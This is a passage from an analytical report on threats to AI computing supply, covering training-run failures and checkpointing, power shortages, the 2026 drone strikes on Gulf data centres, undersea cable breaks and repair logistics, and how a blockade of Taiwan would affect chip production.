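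A failure every three hours is realistic for a large training run. According to *Checkmate* (2025), Meta reported 2 failures per 100,000 GPU-hours when training Llama 3, or about one every three hours with 16,384 GPUs. The table applies that rate to runs of other sizes, assuming one-minute saves.

| GPUs | Average time between failures | Best interval | Average work lost per failure | Share of time lost |
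|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 24 hours | 54 minutes | 27 minutes | 4% |
| 16,384 | 3 hours | 19 minutes | 10 minutes | 10% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 8 minutes | 4 minutes | 26% |

Developers of the largest runs therefore work hard to save faster. If each save took five seconds, the loss at 100,000 GPUs would fall to about 7 percent.

Real runs fit the formula fairly well. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) derives the same rule for Ling-1T, a Chinese language model whose developers saved it every 48 minutes. If each save took a minute, that interval would be best for a run that failed about every 19 hours. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) measured an average loss of 0.98 hours in 23 failed runs on a cluster of 504 GPUs. One training stage there saved every 2.2 hours, so the expected loss would be half that, or 1.1 hours. The formula assumes failures are equally likely at any moment,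 but staff on this cluster often stopped runs just after a save, while runs that failed unexpectedly could lose two to three hours.

Restarting can take longer than repeating the lost work. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a case in which 2,048 GPUs needed 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, to re-establish communication. *SPARe* (2026) distinguishes runs in which repeating lost work causes most of the delay from very large ones in which restarting causes more, and the best interval between checkpoints differs between the two. With a 17-minute restart and a checkpoint every 19 minutes, a six-hour power cut delays a 90-day run by about six and a half hours, or 0.3 percent.

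Power cuts are therefore a small addition to the failures that developers already handle several times a day. But a developer that keeps every copy of its checkpoints in one region could lose months of work if whatever cut the power also destroyed them.

### Services need spare accelerators elsewhere

An operator can pause a training run until power returns, but people using a chatbot or an AI agent need an answer right away. The operator can send their requests to another region if that region has a copy of the model and enough free accelerators. Suppose a company has five regions, each with capacity for 100 units of work. If one fails when all five are 80 percent busy, the other four have exactly enough room for its 80 units. If all five are 95 percent busy, the other four have room for only 20 of its 95 units, or about a fifth.

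Few companies leave a fifth of their accelerators idle during a shortage, but they can pause training or research and use those accelerators to serve customers. A company that uses 30 percent of its computing power for research could in principle cover the loss of one region in five this way. Smaller firms that rent just enough capacity to run their own service don't have this option.

### The Gulf data centres in 2026

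Iranian drones damaged Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in early March 2026, just after the war in the Gulf began. AWS said that drones had hit two of its facilities in the Emirates directly and that another had landed close to one in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

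Cloud companies divide each region into availability zones, which are separate data centres that back one another up in case of a fire or a local power cut. In the Emirates, however, the strikes disabled two of the three zones at once, so recovery plans that relied on a single region failed, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. In Bahrain a second zone failed in April, taking the whole region offline.

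Companies that had built services on AWS advised their own customers to move to other regions. The software firm Red Hat recommended that its customers restore from remote backups in another region, ideally in Europe (Red Hat's *AWS Outage* (2026)). Kong, another software firm, reported errors at first, then an indefinite outage on 2 April. It encouraged customers to move to Europe, Australia, India or the United States (Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026)).

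At the end of April, AWS still expected repairs to take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). In September, it acknowledged that it could not recover data customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three zones in the Emirates (Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026)). It was still working on the other two zones and promised to give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027, about ten months after the first strikes.

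AWS says most customers resumed work in other regions, either from backups or by copying data they could still reach. It has an interest in presenting the recovery favourably and has not published how many customers failed to recover. Still, notices from companies such as Kong support its claim that customers could move. Most of these customers probably needed ordinary servers, which are easier to find at short notice than thousands of accelerators, so an AI company might find it harder to move.

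The attacks may also affect where companies build. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of a planned 5-gigawatt data-centre complex in the Emirates, but more than a year later it had not signed a lease, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. The delay may have other causes. Officials in the Emirates have suggested putting new data centres underground, which would make them more expensive.

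### What a long regional outage would remove

Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2024 that Northern Virginia had 13 percent of the world's data-centre capacity. AI accelerators are distributed differently, because developers have placed many of the largest new training sites in Texas and other places where they could get land and power. But if one region did have 13 percent of installed compute and lost all of it for a month, the loss would be 13 unit-months in the earlier example of 100 units. Halving the supply of HBM for six months causes a loss of 32 unit-months by the end of that period, so the regional outage would have to last about two and a half months to cause the same loss.

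Blackouts in rich countries rarely last that long. Most customers had power again within two days of the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States, and the Texas emergency of 2021 lasted several days. Rebuilding a wrecked grid takes much longer. After Hurricane Maria in 2017, the last customers in Puerto Rico waited nearly a year for power to return.

In those first days, the main concern would be generator fuel. A large diesel generator burns roughly 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour. Supplying the 3,800 megawatts that left PJM's grid in July would take about 25 million litres a day, or some 700 to 800 tanker loads. Data centres commonly store enough for one to three days. After that, they would compete with hospitals, water companies and one another for deliveries.

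Data centres outside the affected region would keep running. The IEA tracks 93 large AI data centres with a combined capacity of 17 gigawatts, an average of about 180 megawatts each. All data centres worldwide have a capacity of about 120 gigawatts. Losing one average AI site would therefore barely affect the total, although it could stop one company's largest training run.

### Waiting for power

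Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that his company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked enough buildings with power. If 8 units of new accelerators arrive each month and a tenth of them wait a year for electricity, 9.6 units are idle by the end of the year, about 5 percent of what would otherwise be running. The loss stays at that level as long as the wait remains a year, even though each accelerator eventually starts work.

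In its November 2026 *World Energy Outlook*, the IEA expects data centres to double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, and AI facilities to account for about three quarters of the increase. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* reports that data centres planned in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the grids there can support at peak demand. The IEA doesn't expect developers to build all of them. It expects shortages of packaging, memory and power equipment to continue in the coming years, and its forecast of electricity use would be higher without these shortages.

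New transmission lines can take three to five times as long to build as renewable power projects, which take one to five years, according to TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030*. IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects stalled in grid queues worldwide, including power plants and storage as well as data centres. It estimates that grids could connect up to 1,600 gigawatts of these in the near term by using existing lines more efficiently and offering more flexible connections.

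Waits for power equipment can also delay data centres. The research firm Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks in 2025, several times the five to eight months it takes to make an accelerator. The IEA found that worldwide orders for gas turbines rose by 70 percent in 2025, and by the end of that year buyers of the largest models commonly faced waits of several years.

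PJM expects its peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, 30 of them from data centres. It has asked FERC to approve a faster process for studying a data centre and the new power station supplying it together, within 12 months (The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*). PJM plans to accept the first applications in late November 2027, so the process can't relieve the current queue for at least two years.

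### On-site power, batteries and flexible demand

Developers who can't wait for a grid connection are building their own gas-fired power stations. The IEA estimates that on-site gas could supply 15 to 27 gigawatts of data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. That is 13 to 23 percent of the 120 gigawatts of new capacity it expects worldwide by then. Only about a fifth of the American projects have begun clearing land or building, and all of them must compete with other buyers for scarce turbines.

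The IEA calculates that a site relying entirely on its own generators needs 30 to 70 percent more capacity than its demand. The extra capacity is needed because generators break down and require maintenance, and because the load of an AI data centre can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second.

An on-site gas plant protects a data centre from grid faults but makes it depend on a pipeline. During the 2021 freeze in Texas, the state's gas production fell by nearly half as wells and equipment froze and lost power, and gas-fired stations on the grid ran short of fuel. A data centre with both its own gas plant and a grid connection could have lost both supplies at once. Diesel stored on site is a more independent backup, but it lasts only a few days.

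Batteries are good at covering power interruptions that last seconds or minutes. The IEA thinks data centres could have 20 to 25 gigawatts of battery storage by 2030. If 25 gigawatts of batteries could run at full power for four hours, they would hold 100 gigawatt-hours, enough to run all of the world's expected 240 gigawatts of data centres for 25 minutes. Batteries are more important for smoothing swings in an AI site's demand and supplying power until generators start.

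Data centres can also use less power when the grid is short of it. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, Arizona, the start-up Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 GPUs by 25 percent during three hours of high demand. Its software slowed down work that could wait, such as training, while more urgent jobs kept running at acceptable speed. The trial demonstrated the method, but at about a kilowatt per GPU it saved only some 64 kilowatts, too little to show how the method would affect a grid. Nvidia, Emerald AI and others later announced a 96-megawatt data centre in Virginia, designed to do the same at a few hundred times the scale. In 2025 Google signed commercial contracts with two American utilities to reduce its AI workloads when their grids are under strain.

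Flexible demand has large potential because grids are short of power for only a few hours a year. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University calculated in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) that American grids could supply 76 gigawatts of new demand without new power stations if those customers cut their yearly use by 0.25 percent, timed to when power is short. The calculation leaves out many limits on local lines, so the practical figure is probably lower. Data centres would lose little computing time, since 0.25 percent of a year's use equals about 22 hours at full load.

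### Who gets cut off first

Texas has made some of this flexibility compulsory. Senate Bill 6, passed in June 2025, covers customers with demand of 75 megawatts or more. Those that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the grid operator reduce their demand when a power shortage forces it to order blackouts. The operator can also tell data centres to switch to their backup generators, and any site without working generators would have to stop computing.

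PJM sought similar authority but didn't get it. Its plan would have let large customers connect without bringing new power supplies if they agreed to accept cuts ahead of an emergency. On 9 October 2026 FERC approved a registry of customers of 50 megawatts or more but rejected that part of the plan. It ruled that this part would intrude on the states' authority and appeared to discriminate against large customers, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*. PJM therefore can't choose to cut off data centres before homes and hospitals. FERC commissioner David Rosner agrees that data centres without critical functions should be cut off first but wants state regulators to write the rules (Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*).

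A few days later the US Department of Energy gave PJM temporary permission to call on backup generators as a last resort before the most severe level of grid emergency. The department estimates that the country has more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation. That is over a third of PJM's load on the morning of the July event, but the generators are spread nationwide and many have permits that limit how long they can run.

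Voluntary contracts may spread faster than compulsory cuts. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) describes new rules that six regional grid operators have proposed for large customers, including options for flexible service. PJM's proposal includes a cheaper option, called non-firm service, under which it can interrupt supply. A data centre that accepted 100 hours of complete interruption a year would lose about 1.1 percent of its computing time. If accepting those interruptions let it connect one year sooner, it would gain 8,760 hours, more than it would lose over the working life of its accelerators.

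## Undersea cables and access to AI services

How much a broken undersea cable disrupts access to AI services depends on which other routes can carry the data and how soon a ship can repair the break.

### How traffic gets around a break

A deep-sea cable is only about 17 millimetres thick, Kent Bressie of the International Cable Protection Committee (ICPC), an industry body, said in a talk recorded in Digital Watch's *Setting the Scene* (2026). Lasers send data along its glass fibres as pulses of light. The rest of the cable protects the fibres and carries electricity to the amplifiers that boost the signal. Near the coast, companies often add steel armour and bury the cable. The largest new cables can carry roughly 400 terabits (400,000 gigabits) a second. Undersea cables carry more than 99 percent of data between continents, according to the *Report of the Working Groups* (2026), which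 the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, prepared with the ICPC.

Most large networks spread their traffic over several cables. When one breaks, the routers at either end withdraw the routes that used it, and neighbouring networks switch to other paths, usually within minutes. The new path may be longer. Light travels through glass at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so an extra 10,000 kilometres adds about 50 milliseconds each way.

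Congestion is usually a bigger problem than distance. Suppose a country has five equal cables, each 60 percent full. If two fail, the other three can just carry all the traffic, but if three fail, there is no capacity for a third of it. Several cables often fail together because they follow the same route. Ponraj notes in *Anchors Aweigh, Networks Down* that cables that look geographically separate on paper can still depend on shared infrastructure. Standard measuring tools often can't show which cable is carrying the traffic.

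### How a repair works

Engineers on shore locate a break by sending light down the fibre and timing the reflection. A repair ship then drags a hook along the seabed to catch the cable, or uses a remotely operated vehicle, and lifts it on deck. The crew cuts out the damaged part, splices in spare cable and lowers it again. ITU gives these typical times:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Locate the fault from shore | 1–3 days |
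| Prepare the ship and load spare cable | 3–5 days |
| Sail to the fault | 2–5 days, but over 10 in remote regions |
| Recover the cable and remove the damage | Hours to several days |
| Splice in new cable | 1–3 days |
| Lower and rebury the cable | 1–2 days |
| Test it | Under a day |

That adds up to roughly one to three weeks if nothing goes wrong. Bad weather can add time because the ship has to hold its position for at least 24 hours to make each joint. Monsoons and typhoons can suspend work for weeks.

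According to ITU, the average wait before repair work begins rose from under 20 days in 2012 to over 50 in 2024. A few extreme cases raise the average a lot. Bressie counted 204 repairs in 2024, one of them delayed by 947 days, which alone adds more than four and a half days to the average. Sofia Connect's *ITU's submarine cable resilience report puts numbers on a problem* (2026) reports an average wait of 22.7 days but a median of eight across a larger set of 3,053 repairs. Most damaged cables therefore get a ship fairly quickly, while a minority wait for months or years.

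ITU mainly blames permits for the delay, since the numbers of repairs and repair ships have both stayed about the same. In March 2024 an African telecoms company expected approvals for a Red Sea repair to take up to eight weeks, and it finished the work in July. The United Kingdom authorises repair ships in advance, and work there starts after about eight days on average. But permits may explain less of the delay than ITU suggests, because the United Kingdom also has ships nearby and the ICPC's members would benefit from lighter rules.

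### Faults and the ships that fix them

Undersea cables have about 150 to 200 faults a year, according to *Who Repairs the Internet in Wartime?* (Nikolich and Gallo, 2026). A fault is anything that will eventually need a repair, and some cables keep working for a while after seawater gets in. About half of the repairs in 2024 involved a loss of service.

Fishing gear and anchors cause most of the damage to undersea cables. *You've Read About Submarine Cable Breaks. Now Read About the Repairs* (Mauldin, 2025) puts their share at two-thirds, while Digital Watch's *Panel 2* puts it at more than 80 percent. The engineering firm SMEC finds that total cable length has grown by 77 percent since 2013 while repairs have stayed near 200 a year, so the fault rate per kilometre has fallen by more than 40 percent.

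About 70 ships could technically repair a cable, but many spend their time laying new ones, and only 20 to 25 are committed to repairs. If 22 ships shared 200 repairs a year evenly, each would have a manageable load of about nine, but faults come in clusters and ships are unevenly spread. If five cables fail together and one ship repairs them all at two weeks each, the last is restored after ten weeks. Africa has only one permanently stationed repair ship, in Cape Town, and it takes more than ten days to reach the north of the continent.

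TeleGeography's *It's Going to Take $3 Billion to Ensure Submarine Cable Repair Ships* (2025) estimates that two-thirds of cable maintenance ships will reach the end of their service lives by 2040, and that 15 replacements and five additional ships would cost $3 billion. That is about 6 percent of the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre, but the cable owners who pay for maintenance have had little commercial reason to spend it.

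### How much data AI services send

Text takes up very little room on a cable. Suppose a million people are each receiving 100 tokens a second, and each token is five bytes long. The total is

1,000,000 × 100 × 5 × 8 = 4 billion bits a second

or 4 gigabits, about one part in 100,000 of a 400-terabit cable. Real services send more than this because they wrap each piece of text in addresses, encryption and formatting. The table assumes that these multiply the data by 50, and compares text with heavier uses.

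| A million simultaneous users or agents | Total, gigabits a second | Share of one 400-terabit cable |
|---|---|---|
| Text, before overhead | 4 | 0.001% |
| Text, with overhead | 200 | 0.05% |
| Agents that each resend 500 kilobytes of text every 10 seconds | 400 | 0.1% |
| Agents that each send a 1-megabyte screenshot every 5 seconds | 1,600 | 0.4% |
| High-definition video at 5 megabits a second | 5,000 | 1.3% |

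Even a very large data centre could send all its text over a small part of one cable's capacity. A 5-gigawatt complex would hold about 2.5 million accelerators at 2 kilowatts each. If each produced 1,000 tokens a second, together they would produce 100 gigabits of text a second, or 5 terabits a second if overhead multiplied the traffic by 50.

Generated video is the main exception. A streaming company can send a film across an ocean once and store it near its viewers. Charukeshi Bhatt, an analyst at the think tank Carnegie India, points out that this doesn't work for AI because every query is new. Eighty million people abroad watching separate AI-generated video streams at the same time would fill a 400-terabit-per-second cable. An operator could avoid most of that traffic by generating the video in the viewers' region.

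Agents are more sensitive to delay because they often wait for one step to finish before starting the next. If an agent makes 500 successive calls to a model on another continent and a detour adds 100 milliseconds to each round trip, the task takes 50 seconds longer. That hardly matters in a job lasting an hour. An extra 100 milliseconds matters more in a voice assistant, because people notice a delay of that length in conversation.

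### Copying data and training across continents

Training an AI model within one site hardly uses undersea cables. The accelerators exchange their results over the site's own network, and the developer needs outside connections mainly to bring in data and send out the finished model.

Moving a model is also easy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte, which a connection of 100 gigabits a second can send in 80 seconds. Training data can be much larger. A collection of 100 petabytes, plausible for video, would take about three months over the same connection, or a little over two days at 4 terabits a second. After a cable cut, a developer would probably postpone such a transfer or pay for capacity on another route.

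Training one model on two continents would suffer more. In the simplest method, the sites exchange a correction for every weight after each training step. For a trillion weights at 2 bytes each, that is 16 terabits per step, or 1.6 terabits a second if a step takes ten seconds. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method lets each site train separately for hundreds of steps before sharing its results. With one exchange every 500 steps, the average falls to 3.2 gigabits a second. The sites could also keep training during a short outage, although their versions of the model would diverge. Developers that link several sites for training have mostly chosen sites on the same continent, which they can connect over land.

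### West Africa and the Red Sea

On 14 March 2024, four cables failed off Côte d'Ivoire, probably because of an undersea landslide. NetBlocks, which monitors internet access, measured lows of about 4 percent of normal connectivity in Côte d'Ivoire, 14 percent in Benin, 17 percent in Liberia and 25 percent in Ghana. The damage disrupted banks and cloud-based businesses (Jain, 2026, *Asia can't afford a 'cloudless' day*). Ghana's regulator expected repairs to take at least five weeks, but service improved sooner because carriers moved traffic to surviving cables, including a newer one owned by Google.

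The Red Sea cuts of September 2025 had much milder effects. Four cables failed, and Gambrell (2025) reported slower service in India, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates. Microsoft said in a notice quoted by PPC Land (2025) that it had rerouted its Azure cloud traffic without interruption but expected longer delays on some routes that had passed through the Middle East.

The Associated Press article *Commercial shipping likely cut Red Sea cables that disrupted internet access* cites experts who thought a merchant ship had probably cut the cables. Fifteen cables pass through the strait at the Red Sea's southern end, and several big ones kept working. Kentik's *Subsea Cables Parted in Red Sea Again* (2025) found that latency between Amazon's data centres in Mumbai and Frankfurt was higher for days, but that the effects on the affected countries' total traffic were subtle. Kentik thinks Microsoft's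 Azure may have been one of the least affected clouds. Azure attracted the most attention because Microsoft announced the problem while its competitors stayed silent.

Gulf News' *Red Sea cable chaos* reports that delays between India and Europe rose by up to 30 percent. If a round trip normally takes 120 milliseconds, the increase is at most 36 milliseconds, less than the time a model producing 100 tokens a second takes to produce four. A chatbot user would not have noticed the added delay, though congestion could still have made the service unreliable.

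### Repairs during the Gulf war

The war of 2026 has made it harder to repair cables and finish new ones. *Meta's massive undersea cable project delayed in Persian Gulf* (Thubron) reports that the French company Alcatel Submarine Networks declared force majeure on its work in the Gulf in March. The company had laid much of an extension to 2Africa, a cable system led by Meta, but could not connect it to the shore. In May, Iran International's *Alcatel pauses subsea cable repairs in Persian Gulf as Iran plans fees* (2026) reported that repairs had stopped too. Iran's Revolutionary Guards were demanding that foreign operators obtain permits and pay fees for cables in Iranian waters.

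Repair ships also could not safely reach part of the Red Sea. By April, electrical faults there had degraded SMW5, a cable between Europe and Asia that had survived the 2025 cuts, according to The Maritime Executive's *Why Network Engineers Are Worried About the Strait of Hormuz Crisis* (2026). Other cables took on extra traffic and became congested.

SMW5 developed another fault in November, 11 kilometres off Pakistan. The Indian news site ETV Bharat (2026) cites reports that Pakistan's internet traffic fell by about 35 percent. The cause is unknown, and nobody has confirmed an attack. Operators rerouted traffic, but users still had slow connections at busy times. Daily Pakistan's *Slow Internet in Pakistan to continue for another 2 Weeks* (2026) gave a tentative repair date of 6 December, 18 days after the regulator announced the fault. Pakistan Times' *Pakistan Faces Possible Internet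 Slowdown After Fault in Submarine Cable Near Coast* (2026) reports that a July fault on the same cable lasted only two days.

Iran has threatened to damage undersea cables in the Gulf. In October, Hindustan Times' *Iran's threat to Gulf undersea cables* (2026) reported that Iranian officials said they had plans to target cables. In November, Ynet's *Iran-linked ships spotted hovering over subsea internet cables after threats, report says* (2026) described at least four vessels that had slowed, circled and switched off their tracking systems near Gulf cables. Iran does not appear to have carried out the threat so far.

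Losing the Gulf's cables would also cut off the region's data centres from customers abroad. One surviving cable could carry the data centres' text traffic if operators gave that traffic priority, but banks, governments and everyone else would need the same cable.

### Sabotage or accident

Some of the strongest evidence of cable sabotage comes from Taiwan. In June 2025 a Taiwanese court sentenced the Chinese captain of a cargo ship to three years in prison for deliberately damaging a cable to the Penghu islands that February. Most other cases are harder to judge. CircleID's *Submarine Cable Resilience Faces Growing Threats From Aging Fleets and Concentrated Ownership* counts 27 cuts to the cables of Taiwan's Matsu islands between 2018 and 2022. These cables lie in shallow water where many ships fish and anchor, so accidents are likely and deliberate damage is easy to disguise.

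The Baltic is similarly shallow and busy. CircleID counts 11 disruptions to cables and pipelines there since 2023. The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that American and European intelligence officials were leaning towards the view that the Baltic damage by then was accidental. In October 2025, a Finnish court dismissed charges over the damage that the tanker Eagle S caused on Christmas Day 2024, ruling that Finland lacked jurisdiction. On 31 December 2025, Finland seized the Fitburg, a cargo ship sailing from Russia, on suspicion of damaging a cable to Estonia with its anchor. The cable's owner, Elisa, said its services were unaffected.

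A few cuts are unlikely to seriously affect AI services in well-connected countries, because traffic was rerouted quickly after past accidents. Cable operators already deal with three or four faults in an average week. If users in one place lose access, accelerators elsewhere can serve other customers, who have been short of computing power throughout 2026. The people cut off would lose service, but the amount of AI work done worldwide may hardly change.

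This record is weaker evidence of how cables would fare in a war. Accidents usually damage only one or two cables and leave ships free to repair them. An attacker could damage cables repeatedly and keep the ships away. Nikolich and Gallo argue that an enemy would only have to damage cables faster than ships could repair them. They describe a covert Russian exercise in spring 2026 that simulated disabling the two cables between mainland Norway and Svalbard, an Arctic archipelago with an important satellite station. Britain, Norway and the United States detected and disrupted the exercise. It is good evidence that Russia is preparing for such attacks, but we can infer little from it about how likely one is.

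### Places with few routes

A single event can cut off a place that has only one or two cables. In 2022 a volcanic eruption isolated Tonga for five weeks, and Tonga's domestic cable took almost 18 months to repair. In February 2023 ships cut both of Matsu's cables within a week, and residents had to rely on a slow microwave link for about 50 days.

Larger countries can also have too few routes. Five of Vietnam's international cables were damaged around February 2023, and full restoration took nine months. Damage to a cable from Syria to Egypt severely disrupted internet service across Syria, and the Syrian state telecoms operator blamed sabotage, according to Telecompaper's *Syria blames sabotage for subsea cable disruption*.

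When a cable fails, having a backup matters more than the size of the country. After a West African cable failed on 29 October 2026, Congo Telecom switched its customers to other links and reported no loss of service, although the repair ship was not due until 11 November (Nigerian Tribune's *WACS Submarine Cable repairs enter critical phase*). In Tonga or Matsu, cable damage clearly does threaten access to AI, but it would also cut off payments, phone calls and public services, which most residents would probably miss more.

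### Protecting access

New routes give the most protection, but a transoceanic cable takes around 30 months to plan, approve and build, according to ITU. Meta's planned Waterworth cable, more than 50,000 kilometres long, should avoid several of the most dangerous straits. Cloud companies can pay for such projects and reroute their own traffic quickly. Bhatt warns that they increasingly prefer direct routes across the high seas, with fewer landings. A new cable may therefore make a cloud company's network safer without helping the countries it passes.

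Changing permit and shipping rules can speed up cable repairs at little cost. Singapore now approves repairs in three to five working days, and Malaysia exempts foreign cable ships from its restrictions on coastal shipping. The ITU recommends that every government name a single office to handle permits and approve repair ships in advance, but its recommendations aren't binding.

Some governments want repair ships they can rely on in a conflict. One of the three operators that maintain cables around Japan, South Korea and China is majority owned by a subsidiary of a Chinese state company, and it has repaired cables belonging to Google and Meta. The United States retired its navy's only cable ship in 2025 and pays to keep two privately owned ships available. Burdette (2025), in *The Regulatory and Geopolitical Environment of Cable Faults and Maintenance*, reports that the EU, India, Japan and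 Australia are considering support for their own repair capacity. Operators of government-backed ships could refuse to send them outside home waters during a crisis, so separate national fleets might serve the world less well than the same ships in a shared pool.

Patrols can deter some attackers and help identify the ship responsible, but they can't watch all 1.5 million kilometres of cable. NATO began its Baltic Sentry operation in January 2025 with warships, aircraft and naval drones, and the EU has funded regional coordination hubs, starting in the Baltic. Acoustic sensing can also reveal a dragging anchor. A device on shore sends laser pulses down a fibre in the cable and measures how vibrations change the faint reflections. This typically works for the first 100 kilometres or so, where much of the damage happens, but a warning is useful only if someone can reach the ship's crew in time.

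Satellites can replace a cable for text traffic, but not for all the traffic it carries. A Starlink satellite of the type launched since 2023 can send roughly 100 gigabits a second to the ground, so matching one 400-terabit-per-second cable would take about 4,000 of them over the same region. But a million text streams, including overhead, need only 200 gigabits a second. Satellites could therefore keep chatbots and basic agents available if governments or companies rationed the capacity and the country had installed enough ground terminals before the emergency.

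Local data centres reduce the need for international connections. A country that keeps a copy of a model and enough accelerators to run it can keep serving users even if every cable fails, as long as the service can check passwords and process requests without contacting a server abroad. Small countries can't easily afford enough accelerators for everyone, but they could run smaller models with downloadable weights for hospitals and government offices.

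## Events that would hit several inputs at once

If three suppliers each fail in 5 percent of years, for unrelated reasons, all three fail in the same year 0.0125 percent of the time (0.05³), or once in 8,000 years. If instead a tenth of each supplier's failures come from one cause that stops all three, such as a war in the region where they all have their factories, that cause strikes in 0.5 percent of years. The three then fail together about once in 200 years, forty times as often.

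Engineers who assess nuclear power stations use this calculation, called the beta-factor model. If each of n suppliers fails with probability p, and a share β of those failures comes from the common cause, then

chance that all fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

| Suppliers | All fail in a year, no common cause | All fail in a year, a tenth of failures from a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.70% |
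| 3 | 0.0125% | 0.51% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 0.50% |

Adding a fourth supplier in the same region barely reduces the chance that all of them fail at once, but moving one of the three to a place where the common cause can't affect it cuts that chance from 0.51 percent to about 0.035 percent.

In the model, the common cause stops every supplier it reaches, and all other failures are independent. The 5 percent and the tenth are illustrative because complete failures of chip suppliers are too rare to measure either. The model understates the difference because it treats failures in the same year as simultaneous, while unrelated failures lasting a few weeks would seldom overlap.

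### Taiwan's share of advanced chips

Estimates of Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic (the most advanced processors) range from 62 percent to over 90 percent. Bloomberg Economics uses the lower figure, a share of 2024 production capacity, in a study reprinted by Insurance Journal (2026). The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom* gives the higher one. Part of the gap probably comes from whether the estimates count Intel, which mostly makes its own processors.

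The higher figure is closer for AI accelerators. TSMC makes nearly all cutting-edge AI chips and does only a small part of that work outside Taiwan, according to an annual AI report cited by the Taipei Times (2026). TSMC also took 72.5 percent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came second with 5.9 percent (finanzen.at's *Taiwan Semiconductor Has No Real Rival* (2026)). Both shares include older chips, and TSMC's includes output from its foreign factories.

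Other companies can make advanced processors, but not in TSMC's volume. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) says that Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometre chips to market in early 2026, before TSMC did. Samsung also has orders for an Nvidia accelerator, the Groq 3, according to Zeng (2026) of the research firm IDC. But TSMC is aiming for 165,000 wafers a month on its 3-nanometre process alone. At Patel's rate of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, that would be enough for 3 gigawatts of Rubin accelerators every month if all the wafers went to AI.

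Packaging sets a tighter limit. Intel's expected packaging capacity for 2027 is about an eighth of what TSMC should have at the end of 2026, so factories elsewhere could probably replace no more than an eighth of Taiwan's accelerators in the first year, and only for designs that suit them. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one estimate that rivals would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world processor production would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. New construction won't reduce the dependence on Taiwan soon, because 13 of the 20 factories that TSMC is building are there (Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC*).

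### How a blockade would unfold

China could begin a blockade of Taiwan without firing a shot. Eyck Freymann, a fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues in Fox News' *Hormuz chaos sparks warning* (2026) that China could isolate the island through market panic, military signals and economic pressure. Drills and inspections might be enough to keep insurers and shipping companies away. *Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025), a study for the think tank CSIS based on 26 war games, assumes that commercial traffic stops after China boards and seizes several ships.

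Finished accelerators mostly leave Taiwan by air, so exports would continue until China restricted flights. In Bloomberg's blockade scenario, China might require approaching planes to declare their cargo or land in China for inspection. If it applied the same rule to departing planes, it could let passengers through but stop chips. Server makers abroad would then rely on the chips they had already received, and Bloomberg expects chip stocks to run out within weeks.

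Fuel would run short at the same time. In every CSIS game, Taiwan's natural gas ran out in about ten days. With no new deliveries, coal lasted seven weeks and oil lasted 20 weeks. Electricity fell to 20 percent of normal by week nine and to 16 percent by week 26, according to CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025). Defense News (2025) reports that all manufacturing stops when electricity falls to 20 percent.

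The government could still give TSMC its usual 9 percentage points, but that would be nearly half of what was left, and the government would have little reason to do so if TSMC couldn't export its chips. Factories would also run short of imported chemicals and gases, perhaps before the coal ran out.

Preparation makes a large difference in these games. Taiwan still had 80 percent of its electricity in week eight when it had larger fuel stocks and had taken other measures, but it was down to 20 percent by then when it had given up more of its coal and nuclear power.

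Outside help could reopen the supply lines, but with heavy shipping losses. When Taiwan fought alone against Chinese submarines and mines in the war games, it lost 40 percent of the ships heading for the island, even with American munitions. In one game with American escorts, electricity fell to 35 percent but recovered within 20 weeks, after the loss of more than a hundred merchant ships.

The stoppage would spread to factories outside the blockade, because South Korean makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and TSMC's American factory would have almost nowhere to send their output for packaging. Inside Taiwan, chip factories would lose deliveries of spare parts and probably many of ASML's foreign engineers. Cutting Taiwan's undersea cables would separate the factories from customers and technical support abroad. Fixing one of these problems would not fix the others. A convoy that restored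 the gas supply, for example, would not bring back the engineers.

If the factories survived the blockade intact but idle, Bloomberg thinks it could take months to restart exports.

A war could destroy Taiwan's chip factories. Many military targets there are close to economic centres, and Bloomberg thinks damage to the factories may be unavoidable. Replacing a factory takes at least two years, and replacing its machines could take longer. ASML plans to make 85 EUV machines in 2027 for all its customers, so if a war wrecked 150, replacing them would take nearly two years of its entire output at that rate.

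### The compute that would remain

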